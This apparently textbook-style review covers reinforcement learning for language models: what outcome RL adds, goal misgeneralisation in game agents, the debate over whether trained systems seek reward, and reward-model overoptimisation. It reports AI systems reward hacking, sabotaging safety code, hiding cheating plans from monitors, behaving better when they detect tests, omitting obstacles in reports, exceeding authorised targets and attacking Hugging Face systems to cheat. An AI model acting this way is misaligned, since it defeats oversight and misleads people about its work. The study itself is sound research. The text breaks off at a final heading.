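Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of the improvement in such models comes from finishing. The study covers 20 released models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, each trained from a model that already wrote out long reasoning. Every test has a limit on the length of an answer, and an answer that hits the limit scores zero. Yang divides each change in pass@1 into three parts:

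- Finishing is the gain from completing more answers within the limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often in completed answers.
- Reach is the trained model's score on problems that the base model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the base model's score on problems where the reverse happened.

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Leaving reach aside, finishing more answers accounts for 18 points of the gain (0.3 × 0.6), and greater reliability accounts for the other 6 (0.6 × 0.1). The subtraction in the definition of reach corrects for luck, because a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time.

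With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82% of the change. Most of this gain did not depend on knowledge that the base models lacked. On problems where the trained models gained by finishing more often at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the base models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems.

At the limits used in training, the pattern depended on whether the base model already had enough room. These are the average gains on physics problems:

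| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose base model often ran out of room | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 whose base model usually finished | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |
| All 20 | +1.7 points | +2.6 points |

Reliability rose in all 16 models in the middle row. The figure of 0.2 for the other four understates their gain, because the additional answers they finished were to harder problems. On problems that both versions finished, their reliability rose by 2.1 points.

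Reach averaged 0.3 points on the same problems and never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the reward-trained model had solved a physics problem. In the larger group of 121, the base model solved 87 when it had 56 more attempts. In another 22, the difference between the models disappeared when both tried again, and in 9 it was due to the form of the answer. The reward-trained model's advantage held up in the other 3 cases and in 2 of the remaining group of 23, for a total of 5 of 144, or 3.5%.

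The base model could already produce most of the useful steps in the trained models' solutions. Of ten new steps that a human reader confirmed in a random sample, nine also appeared in the base model's attempts. In a separate check of 26 decisive steps, the base model had written all of them somewhere. It had written 17 of them in wrong answers but had not carried them through.

### Does longer training help?

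Most of these models trained for a fairly short time. As Yang notes, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reward training widens the set of problems a model can solve. One of the 20 models in Yang's study is ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps on data that included mathematics and some science.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ProRL v2's whole gain in physics came from finishing its answers, but it also produced two of the five new physics solutions that held up. In physics and MATH-500 together, its base model failed all eight attempts at three problems that ProRL v2 solved at least half the time, and no problem showed the reverse. These numbers are small, and across the models whose training length is known, longer training barely predicted greater reach.

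Reach also depends on how unfinished attempts are treated. Yang excludes a problem from reach if the base model left any of its eight attempts unfinished, even if it never got the answer right. Between a tenth and a third of the total gain comes from such problems. With 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of those the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved by the base model would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points, but the other models would stay at about 2 points or less.

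Other studies suggest that longer training may bring further gains. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that accuracy stopped improving after several hundred steps, and suggests that this may be due to the short training and the size of the models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when they ignored formatting. The model had learned early on to format its answers, while its reasoning improved more slowly.

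### Is the base model a ceiling?

There is fairly strong evidence that ordinary reward training, at the scale of these studies, mostly makes a language model's existing abilities more reliable. This doesn't mean that reward training can never add new ones.

Having some chance of producing a solution before training is too broad a test of existing ability to be useful. AlphaZero is the clearest counterexample. Its untrained network could have played any legal move, so it had some chance, though a negligible one, of playing every game the trained system plays. By this test, AlphaZero could already play superb chess before it trained. Any narrower test has to limit the number of attempts.

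Yue and colleagues note the contrast with games and suggest that it arises because a language model has far more possible actions. The model therefore depends on pre-training to find any rewarded answers at all, but the same pre-training then keeps it close to familiar ones. This would explain a limit on present methods. They propose better exploration, longer training and tasks in which the model can act, see what happens and try again, which might still overcome that limit.

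Improvements in reliability can also let a model learn tasks that were previously too hard. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a ten-step task about six times in a million attempts, so reward training has almost no successes to reinforce. At 70% per step, it succeeds about 2.8% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. A model that masters five-step tasks could therefore go on to ten-step tasks, then longer ones, provided that the skills carry over. Yang's small training experiment suggests that they may not. Repeated practice on 60 hard physics problems raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success on them from 10% to 28%, but didn't improve its results on 293 other hard problems.

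For very long tasks, there is almost no distinction between reliability and ability. A 1,000-step proof has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of succeeding if each step is right 99% of the time, and about a 37% chance if each step is right 99.9% of the time.

In October and November 2026, unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had been open for decades. These results show that systems built on language models can find solutions that people had not already written down. It is unclear from these results how much reward training contributed, because pre-training, the number of attempts and the checking of proofs can also contribute. To find out, a developer would have to give the base model the same problems, tools and number of attempts. Studies of open models with at most 32 billion parameters can't replace that comparison.

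## Tests of which goal a trained system has learned

A rising success rate shows that training is working, but not which goal the system has learned. Suppose a video game character earns a reward for touching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A policy that heads for the coin and a policy that heads right make the same moves and earn the same reward, so more training on these levels can't separate them. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as which is easier to learn and the network's initial weights. Testers can find out which it learned by moving the coin and seeing where the character goes.

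### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested which goal an agent had learned in a platform game called CoinRun. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Its only reward was 10 for reaching a coin, which was always next to the wall at the far right. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions even though the reward in training was right.

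An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some influence. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found that hiding the coin hardly changed the score.

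The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right, although the reward had been for neither. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got that far. But the network's value estimates peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no clear difference to them. A network's value estimates are therefore not a safe guide to what its policy pursues.

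In a second game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was moved, the mouse still went to the corner, as Mini and colleagues' maze network sometimes did. In another version, the mouse learned to reach a yellow line placed at random, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward in training had never distinguished colour from shape, so this choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines.

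A system can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In one game, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. An agent trained with twice as many chests as keys learned to go after keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting a correct sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, repeatedly losing reward, and scored far worse than a policy that moved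 at random.

The agent had the information to detect that its partner was wrong, because its inputs included the rewards it had just received. But in training the partner had always been right, so the agent had never needed to use those rewards to decide whether to follow it.

When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it simply got stuck. Shah and colleagues don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, which they define as behaviour that fits some other goal in a system that still has the abilities the intended goal requires. They count an ability as present if a little further training would bring it out. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or to want anything.

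Langosco and colleagues proposed quantifying the distinction by comparing how well two explanations predict an agent's path. One is that the agent is heading for some square, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it. They tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 0.07 for a mostly aimless path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in most studies researchers still judge by watching what the agent does.

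### Letting regret choose the levels

A little variety in training can prevent the failure. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a designer who adds this variety already knows that the coin's position matters, and in a more complex task the designer may not know which features stayed fixed during training.

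Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested a method that looks for the informative levels automatically. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may never correct it. Regret measures the loss in a single level:

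regret = best possible return in the level − return the policy gets there

When the cheese is not in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse can have a regret close to 1. The method alternates between testing the current policy on newly generated levels and training it on stored ones. After each test, it stores the levels with the highest estimated regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the store tends to fill with levels that expose this. A more advanced version also makes small random edits to stored levels.

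Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyzed the ideal form of this training. They proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any new mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the training program can produce the informative levels and that the reward is correct in them.

The experiments used two cheese mazes and a version of the keys and chests game. The share of levels that could reveal the wrong goal ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Systems given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until that share reached about 10%. In the other maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, they learned the right goal at 1%. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some did at lower shares.

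The most advanced combination still worked in all three games even at 0.001%, but it relied on a separate program that solved each level exactly to find the best possible return. Most real tasks have no such program. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level, and this failed badly in keys and chests. Chests were scarce in the informative levels, so the agent rarely did well there by chance. The highest recorded return was therefore low, which made the estimated regret low, and the method passed over those levels. With this estimate, the version that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

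When no informative levels existed, the methods could succeed only if their edits could create some. The methods can therefore find rare situations that their generator can produce, but not kinds of situations that are missing from the simulator.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Language models go through several kinds of training in turn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used small agents to study how training on a sequence of goals affects an agent afterwards. The agents saw pictures of 8-by-8-square mazes and had to reach an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step.

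Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each. They then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 agents in total. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. For part of the study, they added 190 agents trained with a second object in the maze that did not affect the reward.

Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, including pairs with a new colour and two new shapes, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either. The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although the reward had never required them. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

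An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Across all the agents, the cross shape had the most influence on what they sought, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

Agents also kept earlier goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

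A simplified version of Brown and Young's mathematical model shows why. Every feature starts with a value of 0, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises both equally until the object's value reaches 1.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
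| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.5, so only 0.5 is left to divide between red and cross. The blocking experiments with rats showed the same effect.

The full model gives features different learning rates and lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents, and predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Brown and Young compared it with versions that omit parts of it.

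| What the prediction uses | Preferred object correct | Same, ignoring attempts that reached neither object |
|---|---|---|
| Full training history | 87.7% | 79.0% |
| Full history, but not its order | 87.1% | 78.6% |
| Full history, but no effects between features | 84.2% | 75.3% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% | 71.7% |

The last goal alone was the worst predictor. Order added little on average but mattered a lot when two goals shared a feature. The model also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. When it was fitted only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was about half the error from treating every outcome as equally likely.

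These results are encouraging for predicting learned goals, but the setting was very simple. Brown and Young used one network design and one learning method, and trained each agent only once. Their finding that shape usually matters more than colour may not hold even for similar networks, since Langosco and colleagues' mouse chose the yellow gem over the red line. It is also unclear what the "features" of a goal such as being helpful would be.

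### Reward as a candidate goal

Moving the cheese separates reward from the corner, but no rearrangement of the maze can separate reward from whatever produces it, such as a checking program or a human rater. A system that understands its training could therefore learn to pursue a high score instead of the task, and it would pass every test in which the score and the task agree. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering, or interference with the process that produces the reward, as a possible form of goal misgeneralisation.

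In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained systems probably won't make reward their main goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

Turner's argument starts with how reward changes a policy. In REINFORCE, the return multiplies the change to the weights, but the policy doesn't need to receive the return as an input. Nothing in MENACE's boxes, for example, represents the adding of beads. Turner's example is a robot that learns to put rubbish in a bin while a person rewards it by pressing a button. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Computations about the button would grow stronger only if they had helped cause the action, and Turner saw no reason to expect such computations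 early in training.

Turner answered the objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. He argued that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He pointed out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people want other things. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison and give food and love as examples of what people want.

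He also argued that the convergence theorems don't settle the matter, because they require the learner to try everything. A robot that never presses its own button doesn't learn what pressing it is worth. If the robot later became able to predict that pressing the button would make it care about button presses and stop putting rubbish away, it might avoid the button.

In 2023 Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had already said in the original text that he had not analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument.

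### The case for reward-seeking

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a system that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient updates should therefore favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Suppose human raters slightly prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct. A model that predicts the raters' reactions will score a little higher than one that only tries to be right, and training can reinforce that advantage.

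Steve Byrnes, another researcher, answered that training may never get that far. If reward and task agree in the early examples, the agent may learn the task as its goal, and once it is capable enough it may avoid experiences that would change that goal. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible where the two agree almost perfectly, but less so where small gaps are constant, as with human ratings. Brown and Young's results give Byrnes some support, since early goals persisted and held back new ones. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reward training starts, so reward could be one of the early ideas that persist.

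Turner's argument is weakest for systems that plan. EfficientZero V2 searches ahead using predicted rewards, so it almost literally seeks them. Policy-gradient training can also produce a network that responds to reward. Suppose a network receives its recent rewards as an input and must choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and which one does so changes from time to time. The best policy is to switch after a few failures, and a trained network could do this with its weights frozen. Shah and colleagues' agent had the same kind of input and ignored it, so whether a network responds to reward in this way depends on whether using that information increased its reward in training.

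The range of training tasks may also affect which goal a system learns. *Physics of RL* describes a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with separate motivations for each task. If the skill of working out what earns reward carries over well between tasks, adding enough tasks usually makes reward-seeking prevail. Turner mentioned a similar possibility in 2022. This is a problem for designers because adding variety is also the standard fix for the mistake in CoinRun.

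### What reward hacking shows

Language models often earn reward in ways that defeat the intended goal, for instance by writing code that recognises the unit tests and returns the expected answers. Many readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong. He responded in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" can mean either finding an unintended way to satisfy the test or trying to raise the reward for its own sake. He argued that nearly all the known cases are of the first kind. A model could learn to make tests pass, just as the mouse learned to go to the corner, without pursuing the reward that followed.

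As evidence, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The low rate is weaker support than it looks, because a model could seek reward and still leave the code alone if tampering seemed risky or hadn't worked before. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four games, one of which involved reward tampering. A commenter on Turner's reply doubted that there is a natural distinction between gaming a test and gaming the reward.

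Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, mainly because language models already have a concept of reward when reward training begins, which training can then strengthen. He still predicts that ordinary reward training alone won't produce a reward optimizer.

### Telling the two apart

A model's written reasoning can't establish which goal it has learned. When a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 reports that many people concluded the model was simply seeking reward, but the researcher's own view was "we can't tell what it is".

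The equivalent of moving the coin is to separate finishing the task from getting the reward, and make sure the model knows which action leads to which. Turner has said his prediction would be wrong if a model chose reward without the finished task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from ordinary reward training, without instructions or examples telling the model to maximise reward. A model that kept finishing tasks it knew would earn no reward would support his view.

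Such a choice is hard to set up because the model has to believe it is real. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to do this by training a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model's behaviour should follow the new belief if it is pursuing the grader's approval, and stay much the same if it is pursuing the task.

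Even a clear shift would not show over what period the system seeks reward or where that preference came from. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a system might seek reward for each single action or for the whole episode, and that the two would usually behave alike. Researchers could tell them apart with a case in which giving up reward now earns more later in the episode. To find the source of the preference, they could repeat the test on a model that had never read about AI systems seeking reward. If the preference disappeared, the original model had probably picked it up from text, but if it remained, reward training would be the more likely cause.

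## What happens when the reward misses the intended goal

In CoinRun, the reward matched the intended goal, and more varied training levels were enough to correct the goal the agent learned. When the reward itself is wrong, further training usually makes the agent's behavior worse, because the agent gets better at earning reward for something its designers didn't want.

### A boat race without a finish

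The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

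The learning worked correctly. Circling the lagoon had a higher return than finishing because the boat got three more targets on every lap and would get no more after it finished. The corridor agent with the badly chosen bonus shuttled between two squares for the same reason. Both behaviors are simple forms of reward hacking.

OpenAI's suggested remedies included having the agent imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, and having people judge its episodes. A little of that feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Both methods are now ordinary steps in training language models, but reward hacking has continued.

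### How often large models do it

A language model that writes code can earn its reward by solving the problem or by defeating the program that checks the solution. In June 2025, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in about 30% of 128 attempts at one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% of 1,087 attempts at another. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could read the scoring code in the first set.

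METR also varied the instructions for one task (results reprinted in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero, 2026). With the original prompt, the model hacked 80% of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%. Asking it to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. These rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs. The differences may mean little, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

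Some later rates come from METR, the coding company Cursor, the research group Transluce and OpenAI:

| Model and setting | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version of a METR coding test, early 2026 | Tried to hack in about 80% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max, standard coding test, June 2026 | 63% of its successes retrieved a known solution, in the judgement of Cursor's AI auditor |
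| Coding sessions with real users, August 2026 | Nearly 2% contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening oversight, according to Transluce |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, difficult or impossible tasks | Went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time |
| GPT-6 Astra, same tasks | 0% |

These figures aren't comparable. On an impossible task, cheating is the only way to score, whereas most real work can also be done honestly. It is also unclear whether more capable models hack more. Rogero cites two studies in which they did, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other, and a third in which more capable models hacked less.

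OpenAI built the test in the last two rows after an incident in July 2026, when models under evaluation attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. The models were apparently looking for a way to cheat on their tests. During training, they had exploited one of OpenAI's internal systems for more than two months before a crash exposed what they were doing. Rogero argues that training during this period reinforced the habit.

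Developers' own reports show some progress. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt told it not to. The older Opus 4.6 hacked 45% without the instruction and 37.5% with it. The instruction reduced hacking by nearly half in the newer model, but only by a sixth in the older one.

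Low cheating rates have become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous tester peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, but Anthropic's own audit of the related Mythos 5.2 provides similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, and complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

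GPT-6 Astra's result of zero observed failures calls for the same caution. According to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### What else a hack teaches

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to exploit its reward. The researchers first trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on coding tests. They then gave it reward training on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that had not been rewarded. When it worked on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Rogero reports that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats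 but not from more complex tasks.

The most successful remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model kept hacking, but most of its other misbehaviour disappeared. A plausible explanation is that in the text a model learns from, people who cheat against instructions tend to do other bad things, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens those behaviours too. Permitted cheating lacks that association. Rogero warns that nobody understands the effect well and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

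A second model can read the first model's written reasoning and flag plans to cheat. Using those flags to lower the reward can backfire, because the first model can avoid the penalty by changing only what it writes. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that models trained this way could learn to hide their plans and keep cheating.

A model that hacks may or may not be pursuing reward for its own sake. Apollo Research's test of changed beliefs offers some direct evidence on this question. In that test, o3 strongly favoured the grader over human instructions, and did so more as training progressed.

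### When bluffing pays

A reward can also go wrong when the checking program has no flaw. Suppose a model must judge whether a piece of code is correct. If it answers "buggy", it can give an input on which the code fails, and a program can confirm the failure. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because they can only reveal bugs. A reward given for "correct" when the code passes its tests will also reward that answer for buggy code whenever the tests miss the bug.

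Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Let b be the reward for answering "correct", r the reward for "buggy" with a valid failing input, and p the chance that the model's failing input is valid. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns b, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. To a first approximation, honesty should survive training if

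pr/b > 1

Suppose p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, and GRPO compares eight answers to a buggy program, four of them bluffs and four honest attempts. The bluffs earn 0.8 each and the attempts earn 0.7 on average, so the group's mean reward is 0.75. Each bluff gets an advantage of +0.05, and the attempts average −0.05. The model learns to bluff even though it can prove the bug exists 70% of the time. If b were 0.6, these signs would be reversed.

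Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on small models, with 1.5 billion to about 4 billion parameters, in seven conditions that covered code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They count honesty as collapsed when a model gives the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items it got right. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty collapsed.

Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also survived, because the model improved as it trained. A control called a lottery showed this. It rewards honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate at the start, so at first its average reward matches that of a real checker. In the logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then climbed back to between 68% and 85%. All four lottery runs collapsed. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, which raised p from 0.77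 to about 0.87 and the ratio to about 1.07, while the lottery gave no extra reward for better attempts. Whether a run below the threshold stays honest therefore depends on whether its attempts improve before bluffs crowd them out.

Paying more for honest attempts is no complete answer, because every update also affects the programs that really are correct. These were the results for the two code models:

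| Ratio pr/b | Buggy programs | Correct programs that the models still called correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Honesty collapsed | not a problem at this ratio |
| 1.25 | Honesty fell almost to zero, then began to recover | not a problem at this ratio |
| 2 | Honesty survived | 79% and 78% (80% and 74% before training) |
| 3 | Models called 93% and 87% buggy | 45% and 52% |

The dip at 1.25 comes from training on the correct programs. As the model learns to answer "correct" for these, it also becomes more likely to give that answer for buggy ones, until its answers on the correct programs have settled. When the researchers trained one model on buggy programs alone, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. A better method was to begin with a generous reward for honest attempts, let the success rate rise, and then cut the reward. In the harder logic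 puzzles, models trained this way ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for models trained at the lower reward from the start.

Ten collapsed models still contained information that distinguishes true from false. A probe fitted before reward training could tell the two kinds of logic puzzle apart in these models, with a score between 0.92 and 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5. The probe can't show whether the models used this information. Most of the findings rest on one to four runs per setting, and the researchers built the rewards to be exploitable, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large systems.

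The same comparison applies to a mathematics reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when λ is below p/(1 − p), which is about 2.3 for a model that is right 70% of the time. A harsher penalty teaches the model to say "I don't know" about things it knows. With no penalty, a guess never scores lower than admitting ignorance. The same arithmetic may explain why some models that don't hack ordinary tasks start to hack harder versions, since an honest attempt earns less reward on average as p falls.

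In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Leaving out an obstacle resembles saying "correct" without proof, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether a reward caused this behaviour.

### When the score comes from a reward model

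A summary or a piece of advice can't be checked by finding an input on which it fails, so its score has to come from a reward model. That score reflects both the answer's true quality and the reward model's error. Training a policy to raise the score first produces better answers, and later produces answers that the reward model overrates. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Q-learning has a similar problem, because it favours actions whose estimated values are high by chance.

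Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then improved answers according to a small model's score and used the large one to measure the true result. For best-of-N sampling, the true gain followed the curve

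gain = d(α − βd)

The variable d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original policy would write, and α and β depend on the reward model. If, for illustration, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain peaks at 1.0 when the program picks the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises the small model's score but lowers the true gain to 0.66. Reward training followed a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more judgements to train them on reduced the damage.

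The errors can be very specific. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward model that was supposed to encourage a "nerdy" personality. Rogero recounts that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI trained later models on some of their answers, which strengthened the habit.

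A recent study found no such decline within a short training run. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat requests, using a reward model and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. On AlpacaEval, a test in which another AI model judges chat answers, the score rose from 4.3% to 34.8% after training on 1,000 requests, 46.4% on 3,000 and 61.2% on 5,000, with more training steps each time. A second AI judge gave much lower scores, 21.9% at the end, but also ranked this model above ones trained on checkable answers. An error that both judges share with the reward model would look like an improvement.

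### From chat to mathematics

Yin and colleagues mainly asked whether skills transfer between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it can't. Earlier researchers had usually changed the training questions and the kind of reward together, but Yin's team varied them separately, using 5,000 questions and the same learning method in every run.

| Training questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval) |
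|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics and code scores improved by similar amounts regardless of the training. The model trained on chat never received a reward based on a reference answer, but it matched the one trained on checked mathematics on all but the hardest competition problems. On those, the chat model scored 11.7% and the mathematics model 14.3%. Chat ability depended on both the questions and the reward. Another model trained on 46 times as many checked questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval.

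The way GRPO works suggests why, although Yin and colleagues used the related method PPO. An answer check gives two correct answers the same reward, even if one is clear and the other is muddled, so the reward doesn't steer training towards the clear one. A reward model can score them differently if the question leaves room for a difference, but a competition problem with one short answer leaves little.

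Training on one thousand chat requests was enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4%, achieving most of the final gain. This easy transfer to mathematics fits the evidence that reward training at this scale mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, which almost any sensible reward may do. The researchers did find fewer reasoning errors, so the gain wasn't only in format. But they studied single replies from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and left long tasks with many steps to future work.

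### What people see in use

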